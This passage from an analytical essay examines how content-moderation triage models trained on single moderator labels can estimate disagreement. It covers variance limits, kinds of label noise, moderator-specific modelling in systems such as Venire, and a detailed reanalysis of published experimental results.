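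In one of their simulations, a clinic can pay to refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists. The model gives all of these patients a score near 0.5, but some are truly ambiguous and others belong to hidden subtypes that specialists can usually recognise. A referral is worth its cost only for the second group, and with methods that corrected only the average, the clinic referred almost nobody. The panel is most valuable here for cases on which the specialists would mostly agree, because the alternative is to rely on the model. On Reddit the alternative is a human moderator who can already open the thread, so a panel would add much less for such cases.

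### Would a better model remove the problem?

The variance term depends on the model. If *z* contained everything that affects the team's decision, all comments in a group would have the same *p*, so the variance would be zero and *D* would be correct. Language models can now read an entire thread along with the rules and the user's history, so a team might reasonably hope that its model comes close to this.

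The hope may be justified for some communities, but single labels cannot confirm it. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers methods that give a confidence interval for *p* and are valid whatever the data look like. If *p* is 0.5 for every comment, the paper proves that a valid 95% interval must have an average length of at least 0.95, when the longest possible interval is 1. This holds for any number of labels, provided that no case appears twice. The interval must be this wide because the labels cannot rule out the second world, where *p* is 0 or 1.

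Researchers can obtain narrow intervals from single labels if they assume, for example, that *p* changes smoothly with the features of a comment. That assumption may be sensible, but the intervals then depend on it, and researchers cannot verify it from the log. One missing fact about the thread can move *p* from 0 to 1 while the comment stays the same.

Johnson and colleagues show how to use a held-out set of label pairs to build valid intervals for two-way decisions without such assumptions. These intervals can still be wide. Even with unlimited pairs and an estimated variance of only 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of five percentage points, their formula gives a 95% interval of about 22 points on either side of the prediction.

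Single labels can sometimes show that a model is *not* good enough. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes cases that all have a predicted probability of 0.7. Suppose some other feature splits them into equal halves with observed rates of 0.6 and 0.8. The model has then lumped different cases together, so the variance is at least 0.01 and the average disagreement is at most 0.40 instead of 0.42. These are only bounds because any variation within each half remains hidden. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found such lumping in existing vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. A team can use the same test to look for missing information, but passing it does not prove that the variance is zero.

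Training the model to estimate the variance itself does not help either. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that when each case has one label, there seems to be no loss function, the penalty that training minimises, that would reward a faithful estimate. The expected penalty for any given answer depends only on how often removals occur, which is the same in both worlds, so no loss function can favour "no variance" in the first and "maximum variance" in the second.

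The same care is needed with "epistemic calibration", a newer test from *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) that can be checked with single labels. For models that output a range of possible probabilities for each case, the test groups cases with the same range and compares their average probability with the observed frequency. A model that always answers 0.5 and one that always answers "either 0 or 1, equally likely" would both pass in both worlds, so a pass is no evidence about how often moderators disagree.

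### Why the majority score escapes the limit

The predicted majority score *M* depends only on the average. Among predictions based on *z*, *m* has the smallest expected squared error as an estimate of *p*, and a model can learn it from single labels. In both worlds, *M* = 0.5 is the best possible prediction for a model without the thread. Real models may still get *M* wrong, for instance because networks trained on single labels tend to be overconfident, but a better model or more data can reduce these errors. The limit applies to *D* because *D* also depends on how *p* varies around the average.

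Some uses of *M* reintroduce the problem. For example, Venire's 70% pop-up recommends a panel when *M* is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is equivalent to requiring *D* to exceed 0.42. In the second world, it would recommend a panel for all the Marxist comments, although the team is unanimous on each.

Comparing *M* with the first moderator's decision is less exposed, but the distance between them is not quite the chance that a colleague would disagree. The first decision is itself evidence about the comment. If the first moderator approves it, the chance that the next one would remove it is

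*m* − Var(*p* | *z*)/(1 − *m*).

For *m* = 0.75 and a variance of 0.05, this is 0.55, while the distance is 0.75. The two are equal only if the variance is zero. A team can therefore learn *M* from its ordinary log, but it needs some label pairs to find out how often a large distance leads to a real disagreement.

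## Moderator errors, moderator differences and the use of moderator identities

A log entry for the Marxist comment also records which moderator decided it, and a model can use that name. Model Bootstrapped EM, an algorithm for crowdsourced labels, uses names to find unreliable people and give their labels less weight. Venire's model learns each moderator's habits and predicts each person's decisions separately. The better approach depends on why moderators decide differently.

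### Three reasons for the same label

Suppose a moderator approves the Marxist comment although most of the team would remove it. The moderator may have made a slip, such as misreading the comment or pressing the wrong button. They may have a lasting difference of judgement, such as believing that a political description is never an insult. Or the comment may be ambiguous, and this moderator, like the rest of the team, could decide either way.

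The log entry is the same in all three cases. To find out which one occurred, someone would have to ask again:

| Reason for the approval | Same moderator, asked again later | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Removes | Mostly remove |
| Lasting difference | Approves | Mostly remove |
| Ambiguous case | May change their mind | Lean towards removal, but may change their minds too |

Asking one colleague for an opinion is not enough to tell whether a disagreement comes from a slip or from a lasting difference between moderators. If all moderators held the same views and each slipped on 7.6% of comments, two of them would disagree on 14%, the rate found on r/ChangeMyView. If each slipped on 13.3%, they would disagree on 23%, the rate found in Reddit's science community. Slips are probably not that common, but the disagreement rates alone do not rule it out.

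*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using a dataset in which people judged the same items twice. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If someone rejected their own earlier answer, that answer was probably a mistake.

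The chance of disagreeing with the consensus varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between people (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). Chew and colleagues report that ambiguous items were "roughly nine times more likely to be mislabeled", but this is a ratio of odds. For a typical item in their model, the chance of mislabeling rises from about 6% to 35%, or about sixfold. The difference also results partly from their method, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of answers.

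A second analysis counted an answer as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it. By that definition, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People often disagreed with the consensus on these items but stood by their answers. These items were sentence pairs, not moderation cases, but the result is a reason not to treat every minority decision as a mistake.

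### Four kinds of label noise

Label noise means recorded decisions that differ from the label the model is meant to learn, so what counts as noise depends on the goal. If the goal is to predict the majority's decision, every minority decision is noise. If the goal is to predict the removal share *p*, lasting differences between moderators are part of what the model should learn, and only slips are noise.

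Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) formally define random, class-dependent and case-dependent noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. Moderation also needs a category for noise that depends on the moderator.

| Kind of noise | A wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
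| Random | Nothing | Pressing the wrong button |
| Class-dependent | The correct decision | Missing a violation is more common than removing an acceptable comment |
| Moderator-dependent | Who decides | One moderator is careless late at night |
| Case-dependent | The comment itself | Moderators who skip the thread miss sarcasm |

Random noise is the simplest to analyse. Suppose every decision has the same probability *r* of ending up as its opposite in the log. A removal appears if the moderator wanted to remove the comment and did not slip, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or wanted to approve it and slipped, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The sum is the observed removal share:

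observed share = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

If *p* is 0.8, the observed share is 0.74 with 10% flips and 0.62 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, it is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so the labels are worthless. At any flip rate *r* below 50%, flips multiply the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2*r*, but the observed share stays on the same side of 0.5 as *p*, and a comment with a higher *p* still has a higher observed share.

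For class-dependent noise, let *a* be the chance that an intended approval becomes a removal and *b* the chance of the reverse. The observed share is then *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. Comments keep the same ranking as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, but an observed share of 0.5 no longer corresponds to an evenly split team. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.20, a comment that 60% of the team would remove has an observed share of 0.488, so a model trained on these labels would wrongly predict that the majority would approve it.

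Moderator-dependent noise matters more when the work is unevenly distributed. Suppose one member of a team of five makes 60% of the decisions and always removes comments that call someone a Marxist, while the other four always approve them. The removal share *p* is 0.2, but 60% of such comments in the log are removals, even though no moderator has made a mistake. The two figures differ because *p* weights all moderators equally, however many decisions they make, so a model needs the moderators' names to estimate *p* from the log.

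### Which kinds of noise more data cures

More data helps with random noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips don't change how candidate models rank by expected error, so the model that makes the fewest mistakes on a large enough noisy dataset is close to the best one on clean data. However, noisier labels require a larger dataset. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the number of labels needed to tell whether a share is above or below one half grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*r*)², where *r* is the flip rate. This means about 1.6 times as many labels for 10% flips, 6 times for 30% and 25 times for 40%.

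The scores remain wrong no matter how large the log is. With 10% flips, a comment with *p* = 0.95 has an observed share of 0.86, and its disagreement score more than doubles, from 0.095 to 0.24. A comment needs a *p* of at least 0.75 before its observed share reaches Venire's cut-off of 70%, so the pop-up would appear too often.

A team that knew *r* could undo the distortion. Diochnos describes how to estimate an upper limit on *r* from data, assuming that each case has one correct label and that some candidate model gets them all right. Moderation data may not meet this condition. If moderators removed 90% of the logged comments of a certain kind, they may all agree that such comments should be removed but make a mistake 10% of the time, or a tenth of them may sincerely disagree.

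Large neural networks can memorise wrong labels. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, review experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set whatever share of its labels was wrong, and then did poorly on new data. Standard precautions against overfitting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the real datasets the review cites, between 8% and 38.5% of labels were wrong.

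More data does not fix class-dependent noise, because the midpoint stays in the wrong place. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites earlier work in which 20% class-dependent noise reduced test accuracy by up to about 20%, although robust models tolerate uniform noise.

Case-dependent noise can be even worse because the errors repeatedly fall on the same comments. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) shows this with labels from language models, where case-dependent noise kept corrupting the same cases while class-dependent noise spread evenly over the cases in a class. If moderators miss 60% of sarcastic insults, a model will learn to approve them, and a bigger log will only make it more confident.

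If the error rate is below one half on every type of comment, the more common label is always the right one and enough data will reveal it. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses a weaker condition, that the two error rates for each case add up to less than 1. Moderators who miss 60% of sarcastic insults but wrongly remove only 10% of harmless sarcasm meet this condition. Their labels contain usable information, but a model that follows the more common label will get every sarcastic insult wrong.

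Recent experiments suggest that the structure of the noise matters, but not that case-dependent noise is always worse. Islam and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded images and table entries and had a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels then failed in ways they had not when weak labellers made errors at similar rates.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared random label flips with flips concentrated on difficult cases, at the same average rates, on three small datasets. The study measured how much a model gains by requesting labels for the cases it is least sure about. On a breast cancer dataset, concentrated errors reduced this gain by roughly one percentage point more than random errors did at six of eight noise rates. They did not reduce it more on the other two datasets. After Uy matched the number of wrong labels the model received,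 there was no reliable sign that errors on difficult cases did extra harm, and in two comparisons they did less. The simulation kept every error rate below 45%, so it doesn't cover cases where the wrong label is the more likely one, as with the missed sarcasm.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that random human errors are "probably easy to fix", while errors on cases that people find hard seem harder to fix. The second kind is a problem for a triage model because its purpose is to find the hard cases.

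### Comparing moderators with a model

If some moderators are less reliable than others, a model should give their labels less weight. The classical method for estimating reliability is Dawid and Skene's 1979 algorithm. It describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. For moderation, the matrix reduces to two rates: how often the person removes comments that should go, and how often they approve comments that should stay. The algorithm starts by taking the majority vote on each case as the true label. It then alternates between estimating each worker's matrix from the presumed true labels and updating those labels using the matrices, which is a form of expectation maximisation (EM).

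With one label per case, the majority vote is that label. Every worker therefore always agrees with the presumed truth, so EM estimates that no worker makes errors and has nothing to update.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, get around this by comparing workers with a model's predictions. Their algorithm, Model Bootstrapped EM, works as follows:

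1. Train a model on the labels as they are. If a case has several, weight each answer by its share of the votes.
2. Use the model to predict the label of every training case.
3. Treat the predictions as the truth and count how often each worker gave each answer, which yields a confusion matrix for each worker. Count how common each predicted label is too.
4. For each case, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true label, given who labelled it and what they said.
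5. Retrain the model, weighting the penalty for each possible answer by these probabilities.

Steps 2 to 5 can be repeated, but in the experiments training the model twice was enough.

Suppose the model predicts removal for half of all comments, and one moderator removed 90% of that half and 30% of the rest. A comment this moderator removes should be removed with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one they approve should stay with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. Their approvals therefore count for more than their removals. If another moderator decided at random, both probabilities would be 0.5, and their labels would have no influence on the retrained model.

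The method works because the model learns from all the moderators at once. One careless moderator's errors don't help to predict other people's decisions, so a model that learns general patterns will not reproduce them. The model must be flexible enough to learn the right answers without memorising individual labels. If it memorised the log, its predictions would match every moderator's labels, and every moderator would again appear to make no errors. A cautious team would make the predictions in step 2 with a model that had not been trained on those comments.

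### When one label per case is enough

Khetan and colleagues also ask whether a fixed number of labels is better spent on many cases with one label each or on fewer cases with several. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much worse the trained model is than the best available one. It covers decisions with two equally common answers. In the simplest version, all workers have the same error rate *e*. For a fixed and very large number of labels, with *k* labels per case, the limit is proportional to

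√*k*/(1 − 2β).

The numerator rises with *k* because the model sees fewer different cases. β measures the noise that remains after combining a case's labels, so it falls as *k* rises. For one label it is 2*e*(1 − *e*). Working out the expression for one and three labels shows where the balance changes:

| Worker accuracy (1 − *e*) | One label per case | Three labels per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.93 |
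| 0.825 | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 0.70 | 6.25 | 4.67 |

One label per case gives the lowest, and therefore best, limit when moderators are at least 82.5% accurate, the paper's threshold. If all disagreements were slips, the disagreement rates of 14% and 23% would imply that moderators on the two Reddit teams are about 92% and 87% accurate, so both teams would meet the threshold.

The theorem supports single labels less than it seems to. It compares upper limits on the error, and the true errors may rank differently. It also requires at least 786,000 labels for 19 moderators and a 95% guarantee, although the method may work with far fewer. Most importantly, it concerns how well a model learns one correct label per case, and a model could do this perfectly yet give no information about how often moderators disagree.

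The experiments used images. In one, 100 simulated workers labelled CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Each worker was either always right or guessed at random. With one label per picture, the algorithm performed almost as well as a version that had been given the workers' true confusion matrices. Single labels remained the best use of a fixed budget even when only a fifth of the workers were reliable, which put the workers' average accuracy at about 28%.

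Another test used real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted objects that are present with the share of present objects that the model finds.

| Training labels for MS-COCO | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Classical EM | 0.447 |
| Model Bootstrapped EM | 0.451 |
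| Final, corrected annotations | 0.512 |

These models used all of the roughly nine labels per photograph, so their scores do not measure how well training on one label per photograph works. The advantage over classical EM is only 0.004, and the algorithm closes less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the corrected labels. In a separate test with a fixed budget of 35,000 labels, however, Khetan and colleagues found that one label per photograph worked best.

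### What happens to a minority view

Model Bootstrapped EM assumes that every case has a correct answer, as the question of whether a photograph contains a dog does. This assumption fails for the Marxist comment. Suppose 12 of 20 moderators would always remove such comments and eight would always approve them. A model trained on the raw log would estimate a removal share of about 0.6 and predict removal. The algorithm would then count the eight moderators' approvals as errors and give them less weight. This would move the estimate from 0.6 towards 1 and the disagreement score from 0.48 towards zero, hiding the split that a triage model should find.

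The eight moderators would also lose influence over other comments, because the algorithm keeps only one confusion matrix per person. Methods newer than *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (2017) have the same weakness. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), which estimates both annotator ability and item traits, warns that its ability scores could be biased against people with valid minority views.

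Chew and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a single truth is plausible. If most of the variation lies between cases, people are probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some cases hard. If most of it lies between people, or if certain pairs of people consistently accept each other's answers, a single truth is doubtful. The check requires several people to judge the same cases, so an ordinary log is not enough.

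Model Bootstrapped EM could still help a team find an account that labels cases at random, but a triage model needs to preserve lasting differences between moderators.

### Predicting each person's decision

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The model combines a language model, which reads the text, with a recommender system of the kind that predicts which films a customer will like. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. According to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and reports the verdict of the median jury.

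On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed, so it matters whose labels a model learns. But the training data contained five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, and the study doesn't show that the method works with one rating per comment.

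However, a per-moderator model can be trained with one label per comment as long as the data records who made each decision, which is why Koshy and colleagues adopted the approach for Venire. A model that predicts disagreement directly has to be trained on comments that people disagreed on.

Venire builds on BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Successive layers adjust each embedding based on the other tokens. Venire's developers added a token for each moderator and placed it before the comment. By the last layer, this token's embedding reflects the moderator and the text, and a small additional network turns it into a predicted chance of removal.

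During training, the model receives each comment with a token identifying the moderator who decided it. The rest of the network is shared across moderators, so one person's decisions about insults help the model predict everyone else's. Because the token interacts with the text, the model can also learn that someone is lenient about political labels but strict about swearing, which a single confusion matrix cannot represent.

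To score a new comment for a team of 20 moderators, the model runs 20 times with the same text and a different moderator token each time. The 20 predictions yield the majority score *M* and the disagreement score *D*.

The paper's description implies that each prediction counts as a plain yes or no for these scores. That affects what *D* can detect:

| Predicted chances of removal | *M* and *D* from yes-or-no predictions | *M* and *D* from averaged chances |
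|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all 20 moderators | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.48 |
| 0.95 for 12 moderators, 0.05 for eight | 0.6 and 0.48 | 0.59 and 0.48 |

Yes-or-no predictions reveal lasting differences between moderators but can miss ambiguous cases, where every moderator is slightly more likely to make the same decision. Averaging the predicted probabilities would catch both, but it would also raise *D* for comments on which the team agrees and the model lacks the context to predict their decision. Venire's chart shows each moderator's predicted probability, so a moderator who opens it could at least notice 20 predictions clustered around 0.6.

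### What the names add

Suppose again that moderators remove half of all comments that call someone a Marxist. If the comments reach moderators at random, their names can help to explain why:

| Explanation | Moderator A removes | Moderator B removes | Two random moderators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the team always removes them, half never does | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Every moderator is torn and could go either way | 50% | 50% | 50% |
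| The thread settles each case and everyone agrees | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The three logs look alike without moderator identities. Adding the identities distinguishes the first log from the other two, which still look the same. Identities therefore reveal lasting differences between moderators, but not the variance of *p* among comments the model cannot tell apart.

Knowing which moderator gave each label also makes it possible to calculate a minimum disagreement rate, which cannot be done with anonymous single labels. If A removes 90% of a certain kind of comment and B removes 30%, they would disagree on at least 60% and at most 80% of such comments if both judged them all. A and B need not have judged any of the same comments, but the comments they received must be comparable.

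### A moderator who picks only hostile comments

Reddit moderators choose what to work on. Koshy and colleagues warn that this could degrade a model trained on real logs, but they did not measure how much.

Suppose the queue contains 1,000 similarly worded comments a week. Every moderator would remove 200 of them, because the thread shows that the writer is mocking someone, and would approve the other 800. The model receives only the comment, so it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

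Moderator A dislikes bullies, so one week they look for hostile comments and decide 100 of them. The next week, Moderator B decides 100 randomly selected comments.

| | Decisions | Removals | Removal rate in the log | Would remove from the whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Moderator B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

A looks extremely strict, although A and B have identical standards. The minimum above would imply that they disagree on at least 80% of these comments, when they never do. If five members of a team of 20 work like A and the others like B, the model will predict five removals and 15 approvals for every comment of this kind. *M* will be 0.25 and *D* will be 0.375, and the team may convene panels on comments that all its members agree on.

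Testing the model on held-out log entries would not reveal the problem. A's held-out comments are also all hostile, so the prediction that A will remove them is always right. Across the whole queue, the same prediction would be wrong 80% of the time. Koshy and colleagues point out that, to detect this, moderators would have to label extra comments that they had not chosen themselves.

Model Bootstrapped EM would have trouble with the same log. If most decisions on comments of this kind are approvals, its first model will predict approval for all of them, and the algorithm will count A's removals as errors. It will then rate A as the least reliable moderator on the team, even though A made the right decision every time.

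Moderators may also avoid difficult cases. Koshy and colleagues mention the habit of "leaving the complicated stuff for someone else". A moderator who does this will have a log of mostly easy decisions, so the model will have little evidence of how they would decide difficult ones, where its predictions matter most.

### Enough overlap to compare moderators

The bias shrinks if the model's input includes what the moderators based their choice on. If the hostility is obvious from the comment, or the input includes the thread, the model can compare A and B on hostile comments, where they agree. But A has never decided a mild comment, so the model has to predict A's decisions on those from either colleagues' decisions on mild comments or A's record of constant removals, and the log cannot show which prediction is better.

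Moderators therefore need to have handled similar comments, even if no two of them handled the same one. Their comments overlap too little if one person deals only with spam and another only with Rule 2, or if they work in different time zones and see different discussions. A team can check the overlap by training a second model to predict from a comment who handled it. If the predictions are nearly always right, the moderators' records are not comparable.

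Each moderator also needs enough decisions. Venire's final model trained on 3,369 real decisions from r/ChangeMyView, or about 177 per moderator if a team of 19 shared the work equally. Suppose a moderator has ruled on only 20 comments that the model would remove, and removed 16. The estimated removal rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) notes that methods based on confusion matrices are sensitive to sparse data and to one answer being much more common than the other.

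A small team may do better with a less flexible model. When data were scarce in *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025), a method with fixed error rates for each annotator outperformed existing methods whose error rates varied by case. The paper suggests that the varying rates may be too complex to learn from so few examples. Venire's moderator token allows this kind of variation, so it may have the same problem with moderators who have made few decisions.

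*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that when people's labels truly vary, whoever collects them must choose the labeller as well as the case. A moderation team can apply this without any extra decisions by assigning a small part of the queue at random. If each moderator handled 50 randomly assigned comments, their removal rates would be comparable to within about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether A is really strict, but not to detect small differences between colleagues.

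## The measured performance gap and what could explain it

There are theoretical reasons to expect a triage model to do worse when trained on one label per comment, but they do not establish how much worse. The closest measurements come from Koshy and colleagues, who tested Venire's model on one dataset with five training labels per comment and another with one. The model did worse on the single-label dataset, but the datasets also differ in size, task and difficulty, so single labels may not be the cause. The figures here come from the version of the study posted in 2024.

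### Two datasets

The first dataset, which Gordon and colleagues used for *Jury Learning*, contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. A total of 17,280 people rated comments, using a five-point scale. Koshy and colleagues counted "moderately toxic" or worse as toxic, which made 29% of the ratings and 21% of the majority votes toxic. They trained the model on 75% of the comments, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 15%.

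For the second dataset, the researchers paid 34 crowdworkers on the research platform Prolific to apply r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2 to real comments from that subreddit. The workers, all Reddit users living in the United States, read condensed guidelines and practised on three comments that moderators had already ruled on. To imitate a moderation log, the researchers showed each of the 3,280 training comments to only one worker. They used another 200 comments for testing and collected ten labels for each.

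In both experiments, the model predicted individual raters' answers, and the researchers combined these predictions into *M* and *D*. They then tested whether *D* could separate comments that split the raters from comments on which most agreed. A comment counted as split if its five raters divided 3–2 in the toxicity data, or if at least two of its six raters disagreed with the rest in the Rule 2 data.

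The researchers calculated *D* in two ways. The rater-blind version uses predictions for a random sample of raters (100 in the toxicity experiment). The rater-aware version uses predictions for the people who labelled the comment, so it also depends on what the model has learned about those individuals.

| AUROC for predicting | Toxicity, five labels per comment | Rule 2, one label per comment |
|---|---|---|
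| One rater's label | 0.880 | 0.816 |
| The majority vote | 0.920 | 0.854 |
| A split, rater-aware | 0.738 | 0.620 |
| A split, rater-blind | 0.695 | 0.630 |

Every score is lower in the Rule 2 experiment, but those scores are imprecise because there were only 200 test comments. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.71 for the rater-blind score of 0.630, so the true value could be as high as the toxicity score of 0.695. The interval may be slightly too wide because the researchers averaged the score over 100 random draws of raters. Chance is less likely to explain the drops in majority prediction and rater-aware prediction.

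### How the predictions compare with guessing

The rater-blind model correctly classified 70% of toxicity comments as split or not split. Koshy and colleagues report that 30% of the comments were split, so always answering "not split" would also be right 70% of the time.

Their other figures make the model look slightly better. They report its precision (*P*), the share of flagged comments that really were split, and its recall (*R*), the share of split comments that it flagged. For each split comment in the test set, the model makes on average 1 − *R* misses and *R*/*P* − *R* false alarms. The share of split comments must therefore be

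(1 − accuracy)/(1 + *R*/*P* − 2*R*).

For the toxicity test set this gives 32% to 33%, so always guessing "not split" would be right 67% to 68% of the time. The model's accuracy is still only two or three percentage points higher than that.

For the Rule 2 test set, the formula gives 39%, and the guess would be right 61% of the time. For this set, the researchers also obtained a human baseline by asking the crowdworkers to predict whether six other people would largely agree about each comment, and paying them ten cents for each correct prediction.

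| Predictor, Rule 2 data | Accuracy | Split comments flagged | Other comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not split" | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Rater-aware model | 60% | 42% | 28% |
| Rater-blind model | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| Crowdworkers | 62% | 40% | 24% |

The last column also follows from the published precision and recall. Koshy and colleagues conclude that the model predicts controversial cases about as accurately as a human rater. The table supports this, but neither is much more accurate than a guess. The crowdworkers were also strangers to each other, and moderators who have worked together for years might be better at predicting where their colleagues will disagree.

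Triage only needs a useful ranking, so accuracy is not the best measure for it, and both models rank comments better than chance. But even a perfect model could not reach an AUROC of 1, because whether a few raters split is partly luck. Suppose half of all people would call one kind of comment toxic, 90% would call another kind toxic, and the two kinds are equally common. Five raters would divide 3–2 on about 63% of the first kind and 8% of the second. A model given the exact shares would have an AUROC of about 0.80. Under the definition in the Rule 2 experiment, the same model would get about 0.84. The two experiments may therefore have different ceilings, which makes their scores harder to compare.

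### Simulated panels

Koshy and colleagues then simulated a team using the model to decide which comments go to panels. For each test comment, the simulation picks one rater at random and treats that person's label as the first decision. It then ranks all comments by a priority score and sends a chosen percentage of them, highest scores first, to panels. A panel adds a second random rater and, if the first two disagree, a third.

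The researchers compared several priority scores:

- a random number
- the distance between *M* and the first decision
- the disagreement score *D*
- a combination of the two, which the paper gives as 2*D* + *M*
- in the Rule 2 experiment only, a crowdworker's prediction of whether others would agree

The printed formula for the combination is probably wrong. It adds *M* itself, which would favour comments that the model expects people to remove, even if the first rater had removed them. The researchers probably added the distance between the first rater's decision and *M*, because the paper likens Venire's pop-ups to this strategy, and the pop-ups depend on the moderator's own decision.

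The distance from *M* worked best. In the toxicity experiment, it nearly matched the consistency of universal panels once just over 30% of comments went to a panel. In the Rule 2 experiment, this took about 60%. Each comment that skips the panel saves at least one vote, so this saves at least 0.7 votes per comment for toxicity and 0.4 for Rule 2 compared with universal panels. In both experiments, assigning panels with the model worked better than assigning them at random.

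### Why *D* did little for consistency

The paper's statements about ranking by *D* do not quite agree. It reports that every strategy improved consistency more than random assignment did, but also that ranking by *D* did "not seem to improve" consistency. Either way, the effect was small, even though *D* was better than chance at finding disagreements.

The toxicity experiment judges each decision against the majority of five raters, so one can work out exactly what a panel achieves, assuming it never asks the same person twice:

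| Five raters divide | First rater matches majority | Panel matches majority | Gain | Panel reveals a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 100% | 20 points | 40% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 60% |

A panel improves consistency twice as much on a 4–1 comment as on a 3–2 comment, but it is more likely to reveal a disagreement on the 3–2 comment. An accurate *D* puts the 3–2 comments first, so it finds many disagreements but uses votes where they improve consistency least. Even when every comment gets a panel, the panels get three in ten of the 3–2 comments wrong, so if 30% of comments divide this way, consistency cannot exceed about 91%.

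*D* also does not depend on the first decision. On a 4–1 comment, a panel helps only if the first rater was the lone dissenter. On a 3–2 comment, a panel can do harm, because it has a one in six chance of overturning the first decision if the first rater was in the majority. Using the distance from *M* avoids many of these wasted or harmful panels by giving priority to first decisions that look unusual.

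The same strategy was also the best at finding disagreements, though by a smaller margin. If the first rater on a 4–1 comment is the dissenter, the second is certain to disagree. On a 3–2 comment, the chance that the second rater disagrees is 75% if the first is in the minority and 50% if not. An unusual first decision can therefore be a better sign that the second rater will disagree than a divisive comment is.

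### What else differed between the experiments

Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not disentangle" the effect of single labels from other possible causes of the drop. There are many of these:

| | Toxicity | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 80,715 | 3,280 |
| Training labels | 403,575 | 3,280 |
| People who labelled | 17,280 | 34 |
| Average training labels per person | 23 | 96 |
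| Question | How toxic is the comment? | Does it break Rule 2? |
| Majority answered "toxic" or "violates" | 21% | about 54% |
| Language model | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| Text the model reads | First 126 tokens of the comment | Whole comment, plus the start of the parent comment or post |
| Test comments | about 16,100 | 200 |

The toxicity model had 25 times as many comments and 123 times as many labels. A shortage of data would harm predictions of the majority and of disagreement, and both got worse.

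The Rule 2 comments were probably harder, too. Many comments in a general social media sample are plainly harmless, and a model can easily rank these below the toxic ones. Users had reported the Rule 2 test comments for breaking the rule, and applying the earlier formula to the majority predictions shows that the crowdworkers found a violation in about 54% of them. With fewer easy cases, AUROC would fall even if the model had learned just as much.

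It is less clear whether people disagreed more about Rule 2. The share of split comments was 39% for Rule 2 and 30% to 33% for toxicity, but the definition of a split comment also changed, which could explain the difference. If 80% of people would give the same answer about a comment, five raters would divide 3–2 about 26% of the time, while at least two of six would dissent about 34% of the time. The researchers also suspected that the toxicity data contained extra disagreement because the survey never clearly defined toxicity.

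Some of the differences probably favoured the Rule 2 model. It used a larger language model, read more of the conversation and had four times as many labels from each person. It still scored lower, so its disadvantages may have reduced its score by more than the raw gap.

### The case for and against single labels as the cause

Koshy and colleagues suggest that several labels per comment may help because the model can "learn explicit contrasts" between people. When two people label the same comment differently, the model has to attribute the difference to the people because the text is the same. With only one label per comment, it can attribute any difference to the wording instead.

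The effect of rater identity fits this idea. Giving the model the raters' identities raised the toxicity score from 0.695 to 0.738 but did not help in the Rule 2 experiment, even though the model there had far more labels from each person. Still, the crowdworkers may have differed less from each other, since they had all read the same guidelines. The rater-aware *D* is also coarse, because six yes-or-no predictions give it only four possible values, which creates many ties.

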